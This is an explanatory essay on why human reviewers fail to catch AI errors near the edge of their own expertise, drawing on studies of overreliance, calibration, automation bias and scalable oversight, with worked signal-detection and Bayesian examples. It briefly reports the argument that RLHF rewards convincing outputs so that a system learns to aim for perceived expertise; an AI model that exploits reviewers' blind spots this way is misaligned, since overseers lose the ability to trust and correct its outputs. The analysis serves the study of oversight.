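# Why human evaluators miss AI errors near the edge of their own expertise

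## What a reviewer does when checking an AI's answer

A reviewer, or evaluator, reads much of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce and decides whether it is good enough to use. The "knowledge boundary illusion" (not an established term) is the hypothesis that, past the edge of their own knowledge, reviewers mistake errors for expertise and remain confident in their judgment. The evidence for and against it comes from research on overreliance (people accepting machine advice they should reject), calibration (whether people's confidence matches how often they are right) and scalable oversight (ways for a weaker judge to supervise a more capable system).

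Suppose a competent general physician asks an AI system two questions. The first is about high blood pressure, which she treats every week. The answer reads well and she agrees with it, but she would have noticed if it had given a dose ten times too large. The second is about a woman who carries a rare rearrangement of chromosome 21 and wants to know the chance that her next child will have Down syndrome. The answer puts the risk at 1%, in the same even tone, and the physician finds that convincing too.

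The physician is invented, but the second answer, which gives the wrong figure, is a real reply from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, recorded in *Evaluating the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence to Support Genetic Counseling*.

The hypothesis makes three claims about her. She detects fewer errors as the subject moves away from what she knows. The errors she misses look to her like specialist knowledge, where one might have expected them to look vague or odd. And her confidence does not drop to match. Any of these could hold without the others. Someone can be unable to spot an error and know it perfectly well: a participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) wrote that on important questions in areas they knew nothing about, "I would never trust ChatGPT". (That is a statement of intent, and people do not always act on those.)

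A physician who believes an AI's answer about a rare condition will often be right. The four AI models in the genetic counselling study were generally accurate. In *MedBot vs RealDoc*, medical experts ranked answers to patients' questions about rare diseases, and they placed those from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, above those from physicians, including on correctness. But believing a wrong answer may feel no different to the physician from believing a correct one.

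### Knowing, testing and judging the source

A reviewer can check an answer most quickly when she already knows it. She compares the output with what she would have said, and a mismatch stands out. *Generative Chatbots AIn't Experts* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) explains why this works better for experts. An expert expects familiar material to feel easy, so difficulty signals that something is wrong. A novice learns nothing from the difficulty because she expects all of it to feel hard.

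Reviewers can only make this check when they know the subject. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people an AI's answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects in which most of them had no expertise, then asked them to choose their own. Participants usually went along with the AI. Overruling it did not improve their accuracy, since they were right on 33% of the questions where they did so and the AI was right on 39%.

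A reviewer can test an answer they could not have produced, for instance by running the code or redoing the sum. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates this with a maze. If an AI only states that a way out exists, the reviewer must solve the maze or take the statement on trust. If it also highlights the path, the reviewer can trace it to check whether it crosses a wall.

A much larger example came in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and came with no human-readable paper. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the Lean community certified it the next day. People still had to confirm that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann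 hypothesis, which takes some expertise, though far less than following the proof.

Fok and Weld think such a test is rarely available. They sorted 29 results from earlier experiments in which an AI advised a person and explained its advice. In the five where the explanation let the person verify the answer, the person and the AI together beat either one alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three the AI's advice and confidence score were enough to achieve this without an explanation. But Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as verifiable, after the results had been published. Their broader point is harder to dispute. For tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation lets a person check the answer the way a path through a maze does.

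The physician has a version of this problem. In principle, she could calculate her patient's risk from how the rearranged chromosome passes into egg cells. But she would need to know that this calculation exists and how to do it, and someone who knew that would probably have spotted the error anyway.

A reviewer who can't check an answer directly has to judge its source or its style. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He called a statement "esoteric" if the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true, and "exoteric" if the novice can. A statement can change from one to the other. For example, a prediction that an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a given day in 2130 is esoteric now, but on that day anyone there can check it. A forecaster whose predictions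 keep coming true has earned some trust on the next one, and Goldman thought this kind of track record might be the novice's best evidence. He also considered credentials, conflicts of interest, agreement among other experts, and how well each side answers the other's arguments. He was wary of fluency because a well-coached witness can seem better informed than they are.

Much of this transfers badly to AI. The same system wrote both of the physician's answers, so she can't use the author to tell the good one from the bad one. She can infer little about its accuracy on chromosomes from its record on blood pressure, and she would have a record on chromosomes only if someone who knows the field had marked its answers. Tone can be useless as well. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a model that runs on Apple devices and found that it stated about 99% confidence on average, with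 almost no difference between its right and wrong answers. Other models may signal uncertainty better than this one. People still rely on such cues. In *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026) watched 30 adults research everyday science questions with a chatbot and with a search engine. When using the chatbot, many of them settled for recognising the name of a website it cited.

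A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to judge an answer directly can still test it, if a test exists and the reviewer knows how to run it. The reviewer can also always judge the source, which is part of the problem, because it is easy to mistake an opinion about the source for an opinion about the answer.

### Measuring how well someone checks

To find out whether a reviewer caught an error, a researcher needs the ground truth, meaning the correct answer established independently of that reviewer. Some studies lack it, though the need seems obvious.

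Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, had three doctors review replies to 70 real questions about medication, some written by physicians and some by ChatGPT 3.5, a version now long out of date. A specialist with 23 years' experience flagged factual errors in 39 of ChatGPT's replies, a resident with four years' experience in 23, and a resident with one year in 32. The specialist also flagged 12 of the physicians' replies, against four and five for the residents. We can't conclude from these counts that detection rises with expertise, because the study had only one doctor at each level of experience, and the least experienced flagged more of ChatGPT's replies than the one in the middle. The specialist may have been better at spotting errors or may have had a stricter idea of what counts as one (the reviewers sometimes counted omissions), and the study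 had no answer key to distinguish between these explanations.

When we know which answers are correct, we can describe a reviewer quite well with a few numbers. In a made-up example, the physician reads ten answers, five on common illnesses and five on rare ones. She states how likely each answer is to be correct and accepts any she rates at 50% or more.

| Answer | Illness | Ground truth | Her confidence | Her verdict |
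|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common | Correct | 95% | Accept |
| 2 | Common | Correct | 90% | Accept |
| 3 | Common | Correct | 75% | Accept |
| 4 | Common | Wrong | 65% | Accept |
| 5 | Common | Wrong | 25% | Reject |
| 6 | Rare | Correct | 85% | Accept |
| 7 | Rare | Wrong | 80% | Accept |
| 8 | Rare | Correct | 70% | Accept |
| 9 | Rare | Wrong | 60% | Accept |
| 10 | Rare | Correct | 55% | Accept |

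Her **false acceptance rate** is the share of wrong answers that she accepts. Some papers call it the false positive rate. Of the four wrong answers, she accepts one of the two about common illnesses and both of those about rare ones, so her rate is 75%. A low rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer is useful, because one who rejects every answer has a rate of zero.

**Discrimination** is how well her judgements separate correct answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the **AUC** ("area under the curve"), which is the share of all possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which she gave the correct one higher confidence. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, and she rated 19 of them in the right order, so her AUC is 19/24, or about 0.79. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give 0.5. On common illnesses she orders all six pairs correctly, for an AUC of 1.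 On rare ones she orders only three of six correctly, for an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

**Calibration** is the match between her stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Her confidence averages 70% and only 60% of the answers are correct, so she is overconfident by 10 points. Researchers often use a finer measure, the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. If the bands are split at 50%, the lower one holds only answer 5, with a gap of 25 points. The upper one holds the other nine, with average confidence of 75% and 67% correct, a gap of about 8 points. The weighted average is 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 8.3, which is again 10 points.

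In the made-up figures, the reviewer's calibration error is 10 points on both the common and the rare illnesses, so calibration alone does not distinguish a subject where she orders every pair correctly from one where she is guessing. If she had rated every rare-illness answer at 60%, her calibration there would be perfect, but she would still not discriminate at all between right and wrong answers. Giving every answer the same rating is roughly what a reviewer should do if she cannot check the answers but knows how often the AI is right on such questions. So a high rating such as 80% might mean that she checked the answer and found it correct, or only that the AI is usually right about that kind of question.

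Steyvers and colleagues found that people reading an AI's ordinary explanations reached an AUC of about 0.59 or 0.60, barely better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers, which participants could not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to check an AI's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors, and their AUC was 0.77. The tasks differ too much for the gap between the two groups to measure expertise. Noticing an error also rarely led the experts to revise their own ratings.

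### Why developers depend on human judgement

Developers can check a mathematics answer against an answer key, and some code with a suite of tests, without anyone reading either. Legal memos and advice about a particular patient usually have no such check, so AI developers rely on people. In training, they use **reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)**. In its common form, people compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one, and developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the main model so that its outputs score well with the second. Developers and researchers also rely on people in evaluation. In *MedBot vs RealDoc*, for example, experts ranked answers to find out which source was better. Organisations also rely on people to approve work before it goes out. At the drug information centre that supplied Krichevsky and colleagues with their questions,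 a senior physician authorises every reply, and other researchers have suggested letting a chatbot write the draft for a physician to edit. In all of these settings, an error that the reviewer cannot see gets through. In training, the error may also be rewarded. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) argues that RLHF favours convincing outputs and so teaches a system to aim for perceived expertise.

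### The Gell-Mann amnesia effect

An informal version of the idea predates chatbots. Crichton (2002), the novelist who wrote *Jurassic Park*, described it in a speech. A newspaper reader finds an article on a subject they know well full of mistakes, sometimes with cause and effect reversed. Then they move on to foreign affairs and read with as much trust as ever: "You turn the page, and forget what you know." He called this the Murray Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after a physicist with whom he had once discussed it, and admitted using the famous name to make the effect sound more important.

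Crichton's story is an anecdote rather than an experiment, and he told his audience at the start that he would offer no factual support for anything he said. It also differs from the physician's case. His reader has just noticed errors in the newspaper but trusts the next page anyway. The physician has found no errors, because the answer she was able to check was fine.

Gurav, a computer scientist who works on gravitational-wave astronomy, describes a closer match in the essay *the Gell-Mann Amnesia effect*. When reading papers that apply machine learning to astrophysics, Gurav spots weaknesses in the machine-learning half but takes the physics half "as gospel", and suspects that physicists do the opposite. Trusting the physics makes some sense, since physicists often wrote those papers and presumably know their physics. A reviewer of an AI's answer has no such reason to trust the half she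 cannot check.

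## How error detection falls as the reviewer's knowledge runs out

A reviewer who takes half of a paper on trust may approve about as many papers as one who can check all of it, though more of the papers she approves will be wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise, offers a simple way to model this and to calculate how many more errors she misses as her knowledge runs out.

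### A model of the reviewer

Suppose each output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. A dose that looks too high adds to this evidence, and so does a step that doesn't follow. Correct outputs produce some of it too, because true statements can sound odd. In the model, the evidence from correct outputs follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). The evidence from wrong outputs follows the same curve shifted up by d, written N(d,1). The reviewer rejects an output if the evidence exceeds a threshold c and otherwise accepts it.

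The reviewer's knowledge of the subject sets d, the distance between the curves for correct and wrong outputs. At d = 3 the curves barely overlap, and nearly all wrong outputs look worse to her than a typical correct one. At d = 0 the curves coincide, so she can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Her false acceptance rate is the share of the wrong-output curve below her threshold c, which is Φ(c − d), where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from N(0,1) falls below x. She accepts correct outputs at the rate Φ(c) regardless of d. Her AUC is Φ(d/√2).

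Now let c be 1 and let 10% of the outputs be wrong.

| d | AUC | False acceptance rate | Share of all outputs accepted | Errors among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 2% | 76% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 16% | 77% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 50% | 81% | 6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 84% | 84% | 10% |

At d = 0, her review doesn't lower the error rate. One output in ten is wrong before she reads them, and one in ten of those she accepts is still wrong, over thirty times the share at d = 3. Yet her own work looks almost the same to her, because most outputs are correct and she treats those exactly as she did at d = 3. She accepts 84% of outputs instead of 76%, and in a batch of 50, chance alone would typically move that figure by about six points.

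The share of the outputs she rejects that are actually wrong falls from 41% at d = 3 to 10% at d = 0. She would need an answer key, or someone who knows the subject, to discover this decline.

This assumes that the threshold stays fixed. A reviewer who realised she was out of her depth could lower it to reject more wrong outputs, but she would also reject more correct ones. At d = 1, she could bring her false acceptance rate back down to 2% by setting c to −1, but she would then reject 84% of correct outputs. At d = 0, no threshold helps, because she accepts wrong and correct outputs at the same rate wherever she sets it.

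### What specialists and outsiders catch

An early test with AI-written text involved people who maintain ontologies, which are structured catalogues of the terms in a field. The Cell Ontology, for example, defines a mitral cell and classifies it as an interneuron. In *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)*, Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues (2023) had AI models write definitions for recently added terms and mixed them with definitions by human curators. Twenty-four ontology editors and curators, many of whom co-wrote the paper, scored the definitions from 1 to 5 without knowing where each came from. The human definitions averaged 4.07 for overall usefulness, and those from the best-scoring AI model averaged 3.63.

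Evaluators could also rate their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 5. Where confidence was lowest, they scored the human and AI definitions about equally. The gap in favour of the human definitions widened as confidence rose, with a correlation of 0.973. That correlation rests on at most five points, one for each confidence level, and each point is an average that hides how much evaluators differed. The study also had no answer key for the definitions, and confident evaluators may have preferred the human ones partly because they recognised their ontology's house style.

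Toro and colleagues call this the "gaslighting effect", because several evaluators said they felt the AI was gaslighting them, and they conclude that novices are easier to trick. The result supports the claim that detection falls as knowledge runs out, but it counts against the claim that confidence stays up, since evaluators failed to tell the definitions apart in exactly the cases where they said they were unsure. An evaluator who gives two definitions the same score and rates her confidence 1 out of 5 has arguably not been tricked.

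*Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested eight people on 200 radiology reports whose errors were already known. Half the reports were free of errors, and the other half contained 120 errors in total. Radiologists had made these errors in routine work, so the study tests how people check a text, not how they respond to an AI. The last column of the table below gives the d that would produce each group's results in the model.

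| Readers (two of each) | Errors caught | Correct reports flagged | Implied d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 0% | Cannot be calculated |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 1% | 3.2 |
| Other physicians | 66% | 13% | 1.5 |
| Non-physicians | 38% | 17% | 0.6 |

These values of d are rough because each group had only two people, but they fall steeply as the readers' expertise gets further from radiology. Seniority within radiology made no visible difference.

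The non-physicians did not keep to a fixed threshold, though, and flagged many more of the correct reports. If one report in ten contained an error, junior radiologists would approve about 91% of reports at these rates, and non-physicians about 81%. The non-physicians would therefore be more suspicious but still let through about three times as many errors. These readers knew they were looking for errors, and someone approving drafts at the end of a shift may be less suspicious.

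Reviewers outside radiology did worst on omissions. Junior radiologists caught 72% of them, other physicians 59% and non-physicians 20%. When a report put a finding in the wrong location, junior radiologists and other physicians both caught 88% of the errors, and non-physicians caught 48%. There were only about 30 errors of each kind, but the pattern makes sense because a wrong location may contradict something else in the report, while noticing an omission requires knowing what should have been there.

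Specialists can also miss many errors. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (2026), three radiologists read 300 reports that all contained errors and correctly identified 67%, 53% and 45% of them. In *EduPanel*, experts checking an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. That implies a d of about 1.1, lower than the d for physicians reading outside their specialty in Zhou's study. So d depends on how hard the errors are to see as well as on how much the reviewer knows.

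People in these studies set out to judge a text, but a reviewer may instead meet a wrong AI output while trying to decide something else. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. For each case, some residents saw an estimate that agreed with expert opinion, and others saw one that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points.

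Ten of the residents were in their first three years of training. They recommended the right next step in 77% of cases when the estimate was good and 45% when it was bad. For the ten advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, the figures were 91% and 89%. The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The early residents' median rating was 4 for good estimates and 3 for bad ones, while the advanced residents' median ratings were 5 and 1. In the model's terms, the two curves were far apart for the advanced residents and close together for the early ones.

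The drop was largest in the malignant cases, where it would do the most harm. A falsely reassuring estimate cut the early residents' accuracy in these cases from 92% to 48%. The groups were small, and two radiologists decided the right answers. Seniority and the breast-imaging rotation went together, so the study can't show whether specialty knowledge or just more years in medicine protected the advanced residents.

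### The errors experts expected outsiders to miss

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) investigated what kinds of error get past an outsider, which detection rates don't show. They asked scientists to judge an AI system's answers about papers the scientists had written. Three experts on the research team helped draw up a list of error types, and ten others then tested it. The ten had 10 to 45 years of research experience, and each wrote twelve questions about three of their own papers. The final list has 20 error patterns in seven categories. The system used a small open model that is now well out of date, so the kinds of error are more informative than their frequency.

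Five of the ten worried about answers that were partly wrong but sounded plausible and would mislead non-experts. One had asked what a diffractive optic is, and the system answered that it changes light through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. These are real processes, and a reader who half remembers school physics would probably accept the answer, but it left out diffraction, which is how a diffractive optic works. In an earlier answer, the system expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" when it means blade-vortex interaction, then built a consistent explanation on the wrong term. Consistency is one of the few things an outsider can check, and here it would have made the wrong answer seem more credible.

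Another kind of error contained no false statement. When the same expert asked how diffractive optics are made, the system described their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the expert said. "But it's not the question that was asked." A reader who doesn't know how diffractive optics are made could easily mistake this for an answer. Experts also worried about answers that ignored a whole section of a paper, or one of several papers, because only someone who had read the papers closely would notice. The non-physicians had the same difficulty with omissions in radiology reports.

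These are all experts' predictions about other people. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not test whether the answers misled non-experts.

The ten experts also missed errors that took almost no expertise to find. The system often invented parts of its citations, such as authors' names, journals and page numbers. While commenting freely, only one expert noticed, after seeing mistakes in their own name. The researchers then gave the experts a checklist of 34 questions about specific types of error. It was tiring to use, but by the paper's tally eight experts found invented citation details (the text names five). Their knowledge of the field had not changed. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts had not known that AI systems invent citations, and that checking references is tedious when time is short.

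### Missing knowledge and missing scrutiny

A reviewer can miss an error because she could not have recognised it, because she did not look, or because she did not object. The false acceptance rate alone can't distinguish these causes. In the model, losing knowledge lowers d, and greater leniency raises the threshold c. If an expert with a d of 3 raises her threshold from 1 to 2, her false acceptance rate climbs from 2% to 16%, the same rate she would have if her d had dropped to 2 instead. The two cases differ only in how many correct outputs are wrongly rejected, which is 2% for the lenient expert and 16% for the less knowledgeable reviewer. A reviewer who never looks at the citations has a d of zero for invented citations, however much she knows.

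In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) designed an experiment in which a lack of knowledge could hardly explain missed errors. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's work on an exercise, with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a list marking each of the five answers right or wrong. The grade was either too harsh (four answers were right and a fair grade was 8) or too lenient (one was right and a fair grade was 2). The researchers told teachers, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the grade. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

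In the harsh version, teachers ended up 1.38 points from the fair grade on average when they thought a colleague had set the original grade, and 1.58 points when they thought an AI had. Adjusted for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the 1.38-point gap under the human label. The unadjusted difference was about 14%. In the lenient version, the label made no detectable difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out one as large as in the harsh version. In a test of both versions together, the label's effect did depend on whether the original grade was harsh or lenient.

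Teachers who thought a colleague had set the harsh grade still finished 1.4 points away from the fair grade, even though the harsh grade was three points too low and the list in front of them showed why. The AI label widened that gap by about a fifth, so it was not the teachers' main problem. Some of the gap may be honest disagreement, since a teacher need not give five answers equal weight. The teachers were also filling in a survey, for which the researchers donated €0.50 to charity, and might take more care with a real student.

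Megalokonomou offers an explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026): "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The teachers' ratings make this less convincing. They rated the AI grader as less able than the human colleague in both versions of the experiment, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. They also gave these ratings only after they had graded the work.

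The effect of the AI label on harsh grades was clearest among teachers with postgraduate degrees, those under 51 and those who rated their technological skills highly, so education and comfort with technology did not prevent it. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain because some of the confidence intervals overlap.

### Automation bias

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) describes two types of error it leads to. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a teacher leaves a machine's harsh grade in place with the marked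 answers in view. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them to.

The clearest measurement in *Augmentation or erosion?* comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among the inexperienced, 25% among the moderately experienced and 46% among the very experienced.

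When the AI's suggestions were right, the results barely showed which reviewers could have managed without them. A hospital that judged its reviewers by such results would see a difference between them only once the AI began to make mistakes, and only if someone else found those mistakes.

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. They did much worse than the advanced residents in the breast-imaging study, who were hardly affected by bad estimates. The reason is unclear because the tasks differed in several ways (one used images and the other written descriptions, for instance). Dratsch's figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from losing useful help. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation with 223 healthcare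 professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy well below the baseline.

Specialists can lose accuracy by dismissing an AI's good advice as well as by accepting its bad advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average.

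Deferring to the AI can also be sensible for someone who knows less than it does, but a reviewer whose accuracy rises and falls with the AI's provides little check on it. In *ChatGPT in the diagnosis and management of complex polyneuropathies* (2026), neurologists who did not specialise in these nerve disorders changed 22% of their answers after seeing ChatGPT's, compared with 9% for specialists. The non-specialists' accuracy on the leading diagnosis rose from 63% to 65%. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased AI answers removed much of the benefit.

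### Why expertise is necessary for many checks but not sufficient

Reviewers can catch some errors without special knowledge. The non-physicians who read radiology reports caught more than a third of the errors, and anyone can look up a citation. Many other errors, such as a missing finding or a real process in the wrong place, are impossible to catch without the relevant knowledge, however carefully the reviewer reads.

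Knowledge helps only if the reviewer applies it. Suppose an expert with d at 3 and c at 1 properly examines only half of the outputs and approves the rest without checking them. She accepts 51% of the wrong ones, about the same as the 50% accepted by an attentive reviewer with d at 1 and the same c.

It is easier to increase reviewers' scrutiny than their knowledge. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports an experiment in which 93% of participants warned that the AI could be wrong said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who were not warned. Both groups had the same knowledge, so the warning may have increased scrutiny, but it may also have made people more willing to say that they noticed something. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly.

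Reviewers may also check less carefully where they know less. Liu and colleagues report that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. If so, the model overestimates how many errors a reviewer catches at the edge of her expertise, because it assumes that she examines every output equally closely.

A warning might well make the physician with the two AI answers read both more slowly. She would then be more likely to catch a wrong dose in the answer on blood pressure, but rereading the 1% figure in the answer on chromosome 21 wouldn't help, because she would still have nothing to compare it with.

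## Why an error outside the reviewer's knowledge looks like expertise

If the physician does remember, even faintly, a lecture that put the risk much higher than 1%, the answer will surprise her. The model may have drawn on research she never read, or it may have made a mistake, and her surprise feels the same either way.

The reviewer is nearly always right about blood pressure, so an answer that contradicts her on it is probably wrong. When she disagrees with an answer about chromosomes, she is more likely to be the one who is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how the same disagreement can be evidence against the answer in one case and against her own belief in the other.

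### What a disagreement is evidence of

Take a yes/no question, such as whether a drug is safe to use in pregnancy. Let r be the chance that the reviewer would answer correctly on her own, and m the chance that the model does. Assume that they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the model is right and the reviewer wrong is m(1 − r), and the chance that the reviewer is right and the model wrong is r(1 − m). So when they disagree,

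P(model right) = m(1 − r) / [m(1 − r) + r(1 − m)]

| Reviewer's accuracy (r) | How often they disagree, m = 0.9 | Model right when they disagree, m = 0.9 | Model right when they disagree, m = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 11% | 8% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 50% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 42% | 86% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 90% | 99% |

In the third column, the model is equally accurate in every row, and only the reviewer changes. A specialist with r at 0.99 should treat a disagreement as a sign of model error, since the model is right in only 8% of disagreements. When r is 0.9, the model is right half the time. When r is 0.6, it is right 86% of the time, so a disagreement is good evidence that the reviewer is missing something.

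When r = 0.5, she is guessing and the formula reduces to m. Her trust in the answer then depends only on how accurate she believes the model is.

### Why sensible deference lets the errors through

When m is larger than r, the formula gives the model a more than 50% chance of being right in a disagreement, so a reviewer who is less accurate than the model should side with it. Imagine 1,000 questions with r at 0.6 and m at 0.9. The model gets 100 wrong. The reviewer disagrees with it on 420, and the model is right on 360 of those. If she insists on her own answers, she corrects 60 errors but introduces 360, which leaves 60% of the answers correct, compared with 90% if she defers.

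But then she accepts all 100 of the model's errors, including 60 on questions where she had the right answer and gave it up for a good reason. Her false acceptance rate is 100%, the same as if nobody had reviewed the answers.

Her first opinions still carry some information. The model is wrong in 14% of the cases where she disagrees with it and 7% of those where she agrees, so a note of her objections would help a second reviewer decide where to look. That information is lost if she simply approves the answers. At r = 0.5, her objections would not help, because the model is wrong 10% of the time whether she agrees or not.

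The last column of the table shows a better model, with m at 0.99. Even the specialist is now right only half the time when disagreeing with it. A reviewer at 0.9 objects to 108 of 1,000 answers, and 99 of her objections are mistaken. The model makes only 10 errors, down from 100. She would have answered nine of those ten questions correctly herself, but because most of her objections are mistaken, she has good reason to dismiss her doubts about them.

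Reviewers and models also share misconceptions, since both learn from many of the same texts. In the earlier example, the reviewer's accuracy is 0.6 and the model's is 0.9, so both would be wrong on 4% of the questions if their errors were independent. If both are wrong on 7% instead, the model is now right in 92% of their disagreements. The reviewer's agreement also becomes misleading, because 11% of the answers she agrees with are wrong, compared with 8% of those she disputes.

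On questions with more than two possible answers, the reviewer and the AI can give different wrong answers. This happened in 28% of the cases where participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment overruled the AI.

### When the model is weakest where the reviewer is too

So far m has been the same for every question, but a model can be much more accurate on some subjects than on others. Suppose that 80% of the physician's questions concern common illnesses, where the model is right 97.5% of the time, and 20% concern rare ones, where it is right 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 90%. If she is also right 60% of the time on rare illnesses, someone using the overall figure would expect the model to be right in 86% of their disagreements there, but the true share is 50%. Her own experience would mislead her further, because she can only check the model on common illnesses. If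 it were as accurate on rare illnesses as on common ones, it would be right in 96% of these disagreements.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give a reason to expect this pattern in research. New scientific knowledge circulates first in conversation among specialists, and much of it is published late or never. For example, scientists who built an early type of gas laser from the circuit diagrams naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied the way it mounted the capacitor, upside down just above the electrode. This kept one connecting lead short, which was essential, but the explanation was widely understood and written down only later. A model that learned from the diagrams alone would presumably have repeated the mistake, and so would most reviewers.

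Collins and Thorne also argue that models only seem to get better at reasoning, because people keep writing down more of the answers. But AI systems have found new results on open mathematical problems, which counts against this claim because nobody had written those results down. Collins and Thorne's point about unwritten knowledge doesn't depend on the claim.

In a small demonstration in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) told a panel of AI models that LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves with lasers, had recorded a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling together. They asked the models for a paper reporting the discovery. Only one or two of the models noted that a neutron star cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None noted that the system's gravitational waves would be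 too low in frequency for LIGO to detect. Most readers outside astrophysics would miss both problems. However, the prompt presented the discovery as fact and did not ask the models to check it.

A model can also do well on a subject the reviewer knows little about, as GPT-4 seems to have done with rare diseases in *MedBot vs RealDoc*. So a reviewer cannot assume that the model is less reliable on subjects she knows less about.

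### Trust and vigilance

People faced the same problem with each other long before AI. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, point out that other people are, on average, wrong no more often than we are and know things we don't. We should therefore benefit from relying on their competence, even blindly. The greater danger is that they have reasons to mislead us. Sperber and colleagues argue that humans have mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but keep some attention on where they are going, and watch more closely when someone looks distracted or aggressive.

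An AI's wrong answer may set off few of these alarms. The model has no obvious stake in whether the physician believes 1% or another figure, although training on human approval can reward persuasiveness. In a 2013 reply to a critic, Sperber added that speakers are honest largely because their listeners are vigilant. If so, listeners who can't catch a falsehood also do less to discourage it.

Vigilance takes effort, and people may not bother to check a claim if it wouldn't matter whether it was false. Sperber and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Daniel Gilbert and others showed people statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, which Gilbert took as evidence that people accept what they hear by default. The effect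 disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father".

A reviewer outside her field may be in a position like that of Gilbert's participants. The physician cares whether the 1% is right, because her patient will act on it. But if it is wrong, it doesn't conflict with her other beliefs about medicine the way a blood-pressure dose ten times too large would.

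### Fluency, tone and the look of completeness

When an answer goes beyond what a reviewer knows, her verdict depends mostly on how accurate she thinks the model is. Collins and colleagues argue that people treat fluency as a sign of expertise because they have few other reliable signs. This works fairly well with human authors, since a person usually has to study a subject for some time before writing about it smoothly.

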